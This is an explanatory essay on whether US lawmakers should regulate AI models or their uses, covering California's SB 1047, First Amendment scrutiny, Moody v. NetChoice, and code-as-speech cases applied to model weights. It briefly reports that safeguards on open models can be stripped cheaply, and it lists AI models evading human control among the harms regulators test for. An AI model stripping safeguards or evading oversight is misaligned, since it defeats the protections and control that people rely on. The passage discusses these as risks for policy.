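# Regulating AI models or their uses: First Amendment limits and effects on risk

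## What is the choice between regulating AI models and their uses, and how do courts test it?

Lawmakers in the United States who want to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate AI models or their uses. A development rule limits or sets conditions on training, releasing or distributing a model. A use rule forbids or sets conditions on a particular application of AI, such as screening job applicants, whichever model is used. A third approach is tort liability, the duty to pay damages to someone harmed by a wrongful act, careless conduct or a defective product. Any of these can conflict with the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction, because many AI models take in and produce words, pictures and computer code. Lawmakers therefore have to consider both how much harm a rule would prevent and whether a court would uphold it.

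### Where a law can act

To train a model, its developer (a company or person) runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model handles a large body of data well. Those numbers, the model weights, determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, or publish them as open weights, which other people can run and change without asking. At deployment, a company called the deployer offers the model to customers or builds it into a product. The deployer may be the developer, a bank, a hospital or a two-person startup. Users then make requests, and the model produces outputs such as essays, working programs, or actions like purchases. Any harm usually occurs after the output, when a person or another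 machine acts on it.

A law can apply at any of these points, and the choice determines whom it covers and how much is known by then. A rule on training the largest models covers a handful of companies, but at that stage nobody can be sure what the finished model will do. By the time a court hears a damages suit, most of the facts are available, but the injury has already happened. Developers cannot recall copies of a model once they release its weights, and safeguards do not reliably survive release. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

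### Who favours which approach, and why

Witnesses argued for both positions at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a new federal agency that would license AI models against safety standards, according to a summary by the law firm Bradley, *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation* (2023). Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", meaning rules for the deployment of AI in specific cases rather than for the technology itself. She gave the example of a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for those two products depend mainly on their use and not on the wrench. Under her proposal, a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment would face stricter rules than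 a chatbot that recommends restaurants. This early proposal for regulating uses still placed a duty on developers, who would have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data went into it.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the same argument in TIME in August 2024, using an electric motor as his example instead of a wrench. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng concluded that legislators should regulate applications, and cited a Senate bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography as a good example.

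The slogan came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) pointed to the history of the internet, where American law penalised people who misused the protocols for internet traffic, web pages and email but did not restrict the protocols themselves. He also argued that duties on model-building would favour incumbents, because startups cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as large companies can. Fraud and civil rights violations are illegal with or without AI, and Perault would focus on enforcing the existing laws against them, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training.

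In December 2025, a16z published a fuller plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a week after President Trump signed an executive order pressing states to drop their own AI rules, The Daily Upside reported. Under the plan, Congress would lead on regulating model development, while states would police harmful uses within their borders. The firm's position is no longer purely use-based, because the plan includes a short public disclosure for the more powerful base models, covering who built the model, when, for what uses, in which languages and on what licence terms. As one option, it also suggests a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control.

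This argument relies heavily on analogies that are weaker than they look. Montgomery's airplane is an awkward example because the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and it certifies the engines separately. Wrenches need no such approval, presumably because a wrench adds so little to the damage its owner could do without it. Whether a powerful AI model is more like the wrench or the jet engine depends on what the model can do, which no analogy can settle. In its roadmap, a16z nearly concedes this when it asks lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what existing tools already allow.

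Supporters of development rules worry mostly about harms too large or too sudden for compensation to put right. They include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the backers of California's SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, as saying that with earlier technologies society had waited for the harm and then wrung its hands.

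Free-speech advocates do not fully agree with either camp. FIRE, a civil-liberties group, agrees with a16z that liability belongs to the wrongdoer and not to the tool, and it opposes broad duties on developers. But it also opposes many use rules, including mandatory watermarks on AI-made art and limits on AI content in election messages. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein took a different view at a July 2024 briefing for congressional staff. According to Brookings' *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he thought that rules on end use raised no novel constitutional problems, since they cover behaviour the law already regulates, but that rules aimed at models might raise many.

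### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by a large state to regulate the development of the most powerful models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

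The duties all aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other similarly serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

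Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The central prohibition barred release or such use if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model had to collect identifying information from the customer. Employees who reported dangers were protected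 from retaliation. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve updates to the thresholds.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation, if the violation caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier draft had allowed suits over careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic, an AI developer, objected, and the legislature narrowed the bill. Brookings said the narrowed bill allowed suits only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. That slightly overstates the change, because the bill set that condition for the large penalties but listed court orders to stop a violation separately, without it.

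The opposition included a16z, the startup investor Y Combinator and well-known researchers such as Ng and Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI wanted Congress to handle the matter and suggested that companies might leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the suggestion a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians. He also pointed out, in remarks carried by the NZ Herald, that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI had already volunteered to test their systems for safety. Li argued that the shutdown duty would kill open models, since no one can switch off a published copy. The final amendments addressed her objection by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control. But the ban on unreasonable risk would still discourage open release if a jury could find it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights at all.

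Some critics also made constitutional arguments. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, identified two of these, that model weights resemble code and code is speech, and that a model's outputs are speech. The three law professors, writing about the May 2024 version of the bill, rejected both in their broad form. They also disclosed that they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, which is a separate question from whether it was constitutional.

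The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Fortune (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the size threshold could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

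Only Newsom's complaint about settings supports regulating uses instead of models. A legislature could meet his complaint about size with a development rule based on tested capabilities instead of computing power. Newsom also accepted Wiener's premise that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he raised no First Amendment objection in his veto message. The veto therefore supports "regulate use, not development" less than people sometimes think. In 2025 the legislature took up a new bill built around disclosure. The bill called for developers to state whether they could shut a model down but, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, did not require them to keep that ability.

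### The order of questions in a First Amendment case

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and a developer had sued, a court would have worked through a fairly settled sequence of questions, starting with whether the government had acted. The First Amendment restrains Congress and the states, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and leaves private companies free to set their own rules. A developer can therefore stop its chatbot from joking about politicians without raising a First Amendment issue, but a state that orders the developer to do so must defend the order. Private damages suits can also count as government action, because a court applies state law when it makes the defendant pay.

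The next question is coverage, or whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. Coverage is often confused with protection, the conclusion that the challenged law fails. Job interviews involve speech, but the Supreme Court held in 2006 that law schools were not speaking when they hosted them, so Congress could require the schools to admit military recruiters. Some kinds of speech are also unprotected. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, lists bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation and false commercial advertising, and argues that such speech remains unprotected when an AI system produces it. Lawyers still dispute whether model weights are speech, whether outputs are speech, and whose speech the outputs would be. Sunstein would look for affected people on both sides of the communication, including readers and viewers, who may have a listener's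 right to receive information and ideas regardless of who or what produced them.

If the First Amendment covers the activity, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of speech. A ban on AI-written criticism of the governor would target a viewpoint, making it the most suspect kind of content-based law. A ban on all AI-written election messages would also be content-based, because it would target a subject. A limit on the electricity a data center may draw would be content-neutral, even if it slowed the training of a chatbot.

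Whether general restrictions on AI-generated material are content-based is contested. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub argues that they are in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025). He relies on a sentence from a 1972 Supreme Court decision that bars government from restricting expression because of its message, ideas, subject matter or content. Straub reads "content" as broader than the other three terms and as including the fact that AI made the material. His argument depends heavily on that one word. A rule that treats all AI-made text alike, whatever the text is about, looks more like a rule about how people produce speech, though a court might still find that it burdens speech heavily.

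### Levels of scrutiny

Whether a law is content-based usually determines the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification the court requires from the government. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and is narrowly tailored to that interest. If a less restrictive measure would work as well, the law fails. A law that leaves much of the same harm unaddressed may also fail, because the gap suggests that the stated interest may not be the real one.

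Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The standard version for laws that regulate conduct and catch some expression along the way comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. It has four elements:

- The government has the constitutional power to pass the law.
- The law furthers an important or substantial interest.
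- That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
- The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

Salib and colleagues point out that the Court does not require an "essential" law to be the least restrictive means; in practice, the law must not burden substantially more speech than its purpose requires. Their example is a ban on fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. For rules on the time, place or manner of speech, courts apply a similar test and also consider whether speakers have ample other ways to reach an audience.

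Courts apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic regulation that does not affect speech covered by the First Amendment. The law must have a legitimate purpose and some rational connection to it. The challenger must rule out every plausible justification, including ones the legislature never mentioned. Governments nearly always win under this test, so a dispute over whether the First Amendment covers the regulated activity can decide a case before the court reaches the merits.

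Tailoring comes last, and the same rule can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a state wants to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons and puts safety duties on every model above a certain size. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask why the state did not limit the duties to models that tests show can give such help. Under *O'Brien*, the judge would ask whether the size threshold burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the rule would survive if larger models might plausibly be more dangerous. Newsom objected to thresholds on policy grounds, but in court the same objection would be an argument about tailoring.

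Courts apply separate tests to compelled speech, where the law requires someone to say or publish something. One of these tests is lenient and covers some factual disclosures in commerce. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance or require permission before speaking.

### Facial challenges and *Moody v. NetChoice*

In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that a law is unconstitutional in the company's situation, and a win protects only that company. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the whole law, often before anyone has enforced it. Technology companies have tended to prefer facial challenges, but the U.S. Supreme Court made them harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

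The case concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large social media platforms remove, rank and label users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought facial challenges to both. One appeals court blocked most of the Florida law, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech" at all. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had looked at everything the laws covered. The parties had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but nobody had established how the laws would affect direct messages, Gmail's filters, Etsy's customer reviews or Uber. Outside the First Amendment, a facial challenger must normally show that the law has no valid applications. In speech cases, the challenger must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial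 compared with the legitimate ones, which is a lower bar but still a high one. A court therefore has to work out what the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and compare them with the rest.

Lower courts have followed the instruction. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an order blocking a Mississippi statute because the trial judge had not carried out this analysis. A developer challenging a broad AI law on its face would face the same difficulty. SB 1047's definition of AI, for example, covered any system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which would include chatbots but also models that design proteins or run machinery. The developer would have to account for all of these systems.

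In *Moody*, Justice Elena Kagan also wrote about editorial choice, to keep the lower courts from repeating what the majority saw as an error. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier protected a newspaper's choice of what to print and a parade organizer's choice of who may march. Kagan reasoned that a platform makes a similar choice when it applies its own standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but the Court said that this interest would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because a state may not alter private speech to get a better balance of views. Kagan contrasted this interest with the one behind federal rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. Those rules survived because their purpose was to keep local broadcasting alive, which had nothing to do with what the stations said.

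It is unclear how far this reaches. Five justices joined the whole opinion, and a sixth joined parts of it. Hudson's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) recounts that Justice Samuel Alito dismissed much of it as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that later courts need not follow. In a footnote, the majority also said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own content standards. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) nonetheless argues that the decision protects an AI company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. This is an argument by analogy, because the platforms in *Moody* were selecting among posts that other people had written, and no AI developer was before the Court.

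Any of these tests has to start from what a law actually regulates, and four sample rules differ a good deal on that score.

| Sample rule | Stage | Who must comply | What the rule touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after harm: a court orders payment to a person injured through a chatbot | Harm | Developer, deployer or user, depending on the claim | Money owed for a past injury |
| Banned use: no one may offer an AI companion to minors | Deployment | Deployer | One application, whatever the model |
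| Disclosure duty: a developer must publish how it tests for catastrophic risk | Training and release | Developer | The developer's own statements about its model |
| Release ban: no one may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties | Weights and release | Developer | Distribution of the model, for every use at once |

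## Are model weights, code and training protected speech?

A ban on releasing a dangerous model raises a First Amendment question only if releasing a model is speech. People who think it is speech usually rely on a few cases about computer code from around 2000 and the slogan they inspired, "code is speech". None of those cases involved model weights, and the judges disagreed about why code deserved protection and how much. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the slogan in a case about files for 3D-printing guns, and the losing side has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

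The cases depend on a distinction between two forms of a program, source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or C, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler must then translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that operate the computer.

### Encryption software: *Bernstein* and *Junger*

In the 1990s the federal government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two C programs and later in plain English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department said Snuffle was a munition and all three required a licence. The Commerce Department took over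 in 1996, and its rules exempted printed code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk or the open internet. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) held that the rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression and gave officials boundless discretion. She relied on evidence that cryptographers exchange source code, much as mathematicians exchange equations, because it states a method exactly and lets colleagues test it. Snuffle fitted this description unusually well. Its programs filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until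 somebody added a component called a hash function. Bernstein also wanted to make a political point by showing how easily a programmer could turn a hash function, which the government did not control, into encryption software, which it did.

The government argued that its rules concerned only what the code could do. Judge Fletcher replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech without constraint. People now routinely operate software by describing what they want in English. Fletcher's holding was narrow, however. She took no position on object code and said that much software is surely not expressive. The dissenting judge saw source code as a tool for building encryption machines and thought most recipients wanted to use it rather than discuss it.

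The *Bernstein* opinion is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without rehearing it.

That same month the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, decided a challenge to the same rules in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The plaintiff, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.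 It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court considered what the code could do only after that, when it chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for the rules. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the rules would pass.

### Trading signals and DVDs: *Vartuli* and *Corley*

The Second Circuit gave software less protection in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold a program called Recurrence, which used currency prices to signal when customers should buy or sell futures contracts. Federal law required the sellers to register as commodity trading advisors, and they objected that the program's signals were speech. The court disagreed because they had marketed the program by telling customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", so the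 signals were meant to trigger trades without any thought from the customer. The judges accepted that the same signals might be speech for a customer who treated them as advice.

A year later the Second Circuit (2001) decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley, who ran a hacker magazine and its website, had posted a program called DeCSS that decrypted film DVDs. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools for getting around copy protection. The trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

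The appeals court agreed that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. The evidence also showed that experienced programmers could read object code. But a recipe produces nothing until a person understands it and decides to cook, whereas a program can work at the click of a mouse for someone who understands none of it. The court therefore treated DeCSS as part speech and part device. Congress had banned it because it decrypted DVDs, not because of anything a programmer might learn by reading it. The court compared the ban to a law against skeleton keys to jail cells, which could apply even to keys with slogans on them. It held that the ban was content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

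The *Corley* court considered the alternative that opponents of development rules now recommend, which in that case meant punishing the people who copied films and leaving the program alone. It answered that a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive method. It also quoted with approval the trial judge's reasoning that once such a program is on the internet, someone will use it and every recipient can pass on perfect copies, so pursuing individual infringers would no longer be enough. This part of *Corley* would help a state defend limits on open weights, because a developer cannot recall those either.

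### The gun-file case

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer, including files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by state residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute design files or similar code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or any of its main parts. The ban applies to distribution to anyone in New Jersey who isn't registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted the files, argued that this violated the First Amendment. The parties spent years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, whose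 territory includes New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company and the foundation.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment can cover code but that judges may not assume it does. Anyone who claims coverage must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that involves communicating ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment.

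Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. She reasoned that writing and playing music are always expressive, and that a score, unlike code, cannot produce a purely practical result just by existing. She borrowed examples from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it. If the capacity to teach were enough, every act would be speech, and there would be a constitutional objection to a ban on distributing ransomware or a suit against a manufacturer whose product failed because of defective code.

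The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court treats spreading information as speech. Krause replied that the Court's decisions were not that broad. She thought the files were more like aeronautical charts, which some courts have treated as products, even though they are full of information, because a pilot relies on a chart much as on a compass.

Toward the end of the opinion she listed what a court should examine:

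- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how the writer or user interacts with the code in context
- who is communicating through the code, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what the code communicates, if anything

A law journal post, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), calls this a new five-factor test. That may overstate it, because Krause did not rank the factors or apply them to any file. She did not need to because, in her view, the plaintiffs had given her almost nothing to apply them to.

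Their complaint failed for two reasons. First, it did not identify which of the files the statute prohibited. The company's collection included plain text about federal gun laws, which cannot program a printer and was not restricted by New Jersey. The plaintiffs also listed technical formats without explaining which ones a printer could use directly. Second, even for files within the statute, they had not given enough facts to show that the First Amendment covered them. They alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and Krause treated this as a bare conclusion. The trial judge had explained what was missing and offered them a chance to add it, but they chose to appeal on the complaint as it stood. They therefore lost for good without any ruling on whether a printable gun design is speech.

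Gun-control advocates have described the result more broadly. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the holding. Everytown Law is the legal arm of a group that supported New Jersey in the case. A publisher with a better complaint could still establish First Amendment coverage, and New Jersey would then have to justify its law.

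The court also rejected an argument that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal statute. Krause held that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, whatever else the file can do. This somewhat helps a legislature that wants to define dangerous AI models by their capabilities. But she also relied on the statute's narrow range of file types, and a general-purpose model may be used for almost anything.

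### Does function matter before or after coverage?

*Junger* and *Defense Distributed* conflict over when a court should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, source code is speech, and the court considers its function later, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Under *Defense Distributed*, the publisher must first show that the code is not purely functional. If the publisher cannot, the court never examines the government's reasons under the First Amendment.

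The order matters because it determines who has to produce evidence. In an Ohio case about source code, the state would have to justify its law under intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, the publisher would have to describe its code in technical detail in its first filing, before it could question any state official. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the plaintiffs' request for Supreme Court review, object that this can require an expert to explain an unfamiliar technology before ordinary fact-finding begins. They also compare code with threats and incitement. Threats and incitement do harm through their practical effects, but the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then asks when the government may punish them. The comparison has a weakness, because threats and incitement are always addressed to people, while the code in dispute may not be addressed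 to anyone.

Blackman and Flores also argue that the Third Circuit broke with a wider consensus. They quote a 2022 decision by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which said that every circuit to consider the matter had agreed that code is speech, although First Amendment coverage was conceded in that case. *Corley* supports them less than they suggest, because it treats readable code as speech but excludes a programmer's instructions to a computer, and Krause relied on that exclusion.

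The conflict is also less clear than they present it. The Sixth Circuit ruled on source code, and Krause doubted that gun design files fit neatly into either source code or object code. She also found that the complaint failed to say which files the statute covered, a separate ground for dismissal that would have defeated it under *Junger* too. The Supreme Court could decline the case for these reasons without endorsing her view of code.

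The plaintiffs petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on August 10, 2026, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its brief in opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the Court had not ruled. A request for a response means that at least one justice wanted to consider the petition further, though the Court still denies most such petitions. The petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey as a separate issue, so the Court could take the case without deciding the code question.

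Blackman and Flores report that two weeks after Krause's decision, a federal trial judge in Florida called it persuasive and denied temporary relief to publishers of gun files who had not pleaded enough facts about their code. The publishers are suing San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general, and CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) is their second attempt.

### Weights as instructions or as a body of speech

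The legal argument about weights predates the gun-file decision. In early 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned federal officials that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the source-code cases. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) replied that those cases did not extend to weights. He compared a toy model's source code, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with its weights, which are a block of numbers. A real model has billions of these numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concluded that weights, which people publish mainly so that computers can run them, are closer to instructions for a machine than to a message.

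Salib and colleagues, including Rozenshtein, also argued that no human writes model weights, because an automated process sets them, whereas engineers write source code line by line. They added that no human can read weights either. Leading specialists had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting a single medium-sized model.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) distinguishes a system's algorithms, which do the calculating, from its weights, which are the data they use. In a large language model, which is trained on text, the weights represent a huge collection of human speech. People chose what went into that collection and how much each part should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.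 Paradis therefore sees the developer as a kind of editor, and he relies on *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court described a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive. He limits his claim to language models, excluding those that model protein folding or the game of Go.

Whether weights are "data" or "instructions" probably matters little to the outcome. The program that runs a language model is fairly generic, and the weights account for most of what the model can do, so they shape the machine's behaviour under either label. The gun-file plaintiffs similarly argued that their files did not run by themselves and were "mere information stores". The Third Circuit recited that allegation and still found the complaint inadequate. A developer in that circuit would need to present facts on each of Krause's points, and the evidence would be mixed.

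| Sign of expressiveness | For covering released weights | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Researchers can analyse weights to learn how a model works | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Use in context | Some recipients study or modify the file | Many recipients simply run it |
| Sender and recipient | A developer shares work with other researchers | The file goes to a computer |
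| Purpose | To share a scientific result, or to protest against regulation | To make a machine perform tasks |
| Message | The outlook of the people who chose the training text | No statement that a person could read off the file |

On these facts, an ordinary release of weights for customers to run would probably fall outside the First Amendment in the Third Circuit. A release by scientists who could show that colleagues learn from the file would be more likely to be protected. *Junger* is more favorable to developers because the Sixth Circuit required no proof that anyone was using the code expressively. But that court was discussing a language in which programmers communicate, and a later court would have to extend the holding to cover numbers that no programmer writes or reads. If it did, the state would face intermediate scrutiny, the test that the ban on DeCSS passed.

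### Object code, compressed images and music

Courts have more experience with object code, digital pictures and music than with weights, and comparisons with these expose weak points on both sides.

Object code is the closest comparison to model weights. Rozenshtein thinks courts have been wise not to call object code speech, but the Second Circuit did apply its reasoning about code as speech to object code in *Corley*, partly because some programmers can read it. Being hard to read therefore does not settle whether weights are speech. Kerr had noted that the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone the padlock. The court replied that a padlock and a program may both convey information, but only the program uses a notation people can understand. Weights look more like the padlock, because object code usually translates something a person wrote, whereas weights have no earlier,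 readable version. Specialists can learn about weights with the right instruments, but that does not make weights a notation, since chemists can learn about rocks in the same way.

The image comparison supports Paradis on whether a file must be intelligible in raw form to be speech. Like model weights, the raw data of a compressed photograph is unreadable, yet a ban on sharing photographs would obviously restrict speech. However, a compressed photograph decodes to a picture that somebody decided to show, and every viewer gets roughly the same one. A language model gives different answers to different requests, some of them contradictory, and its developer has not seen most of them. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their source material far more than ordinary compression does, and that they generally don't convey a discrete idea as a sentence does, but he replies that First Amendment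 doctrine has never required one.

The Constitution protects a melody even though nobody can state what it means, so Rozenshtein cannot exclude weights merely because they assert nothing. But a composer chooses a melody's notes, whereas training sets a model's weights. Krause's point about scores also counts against weights. A player-piano roll drives a machine too, but that machine only plays music, while the same language model can write a poem, sort invoices or operate a computer.

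The comparisons rebut the simplest argument against First Amendment coverage, that nobody can read weights, but they do little to prove that weights are speech. The developer's curation is a better basis for Paradis's claim, although readers mostly don't see a model's training text, as they do the selection in a newspaper or social media feed. The claim would be strongest for a model deliberately built to express an outlook, such as the chatbot that, Paradis notes, the Chinese Communist Party created to represent "Xi Jinping Thought".

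Paradis also moves too quickly from speech to strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law gets only intermediate scrutiny even when it restricts pure speech, and the Second Circuit gave a limit on the volume of music as an example. A size threshold for models resembles a volume limit more than a ban on a song. Laws that cover models based on their dangerous capabilities are harder to classify. DeCSS unlocked a disc without telling the user anything, but a language model may help someone make a nerve agent by explaining how. A judge may therefore see such a law as a ban on a device or, by focusing on the explanation instead of the weights, as a ban on a topic.

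Rozenshtein's exceptions narrow the gap between the two sides. He argues that the object code in a video game is not speech, but accepts that government could not ban the game's sale, because the ban would stop people from playing it. A ban on releasing weights might similarly infringe the rights of people who want to use the model. He answers that most people use models in the cloud and do not need the weights. That is a fair reply for ordinary chatbot users, but not for someone who wants to modify a model or keep conversations off a company's servers. He would also apply the First Amendment, using the *O'Brien* test, to someone who published weights mainly as a protest.

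Even if a court ruled that weights are not speech, a state could not ban models for their politics. In a 2011 case about a law restricting the sale of prescription records, Krause notes, the Supreme Court assumed that the records were a mere commodity but still struck down the law because the state wanted to suppress marketing messages it disagreed with. A law against releasing models trained on conservative newspapers would probably fail for a similar reason.

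### Training runs

Training is further from speech than release, because nobody receives anything during a training run. The run consists largely of commands to computers, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit described communication from a programmer to a computer as "never protected". A company can argue that training is a necessary step toward speech, as printing is for a newspaper. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But the Court has also given building-permit requirements as an example of a general law that raises little danger of censorship, even when a newspaper needs a permit for a printing plant.

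A rule on training could resemble either. If it applied to every kind of model above some level of computing power, including models of proteins and weather, it would look like a building permit. If it applied only to models that produce text, a developer could argue that the state had singled out a medium of expression, as Minnesota had. Rules on the choice of training data would be even more open to challenge, because choosing data involves the judgments that Paradis calls editorial. An order to leave out books critical of the police would target a viewpoint. An order to leave out laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses would have a far better justification, but it would still select material by subject, and a court that accepted the editorial argument might apply strict scrutiny. Paradis would also apply strict scrutiny to limits on a model's size, but that is much harder to defend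 when a rule restricts only computation.

### Research papers and readable code

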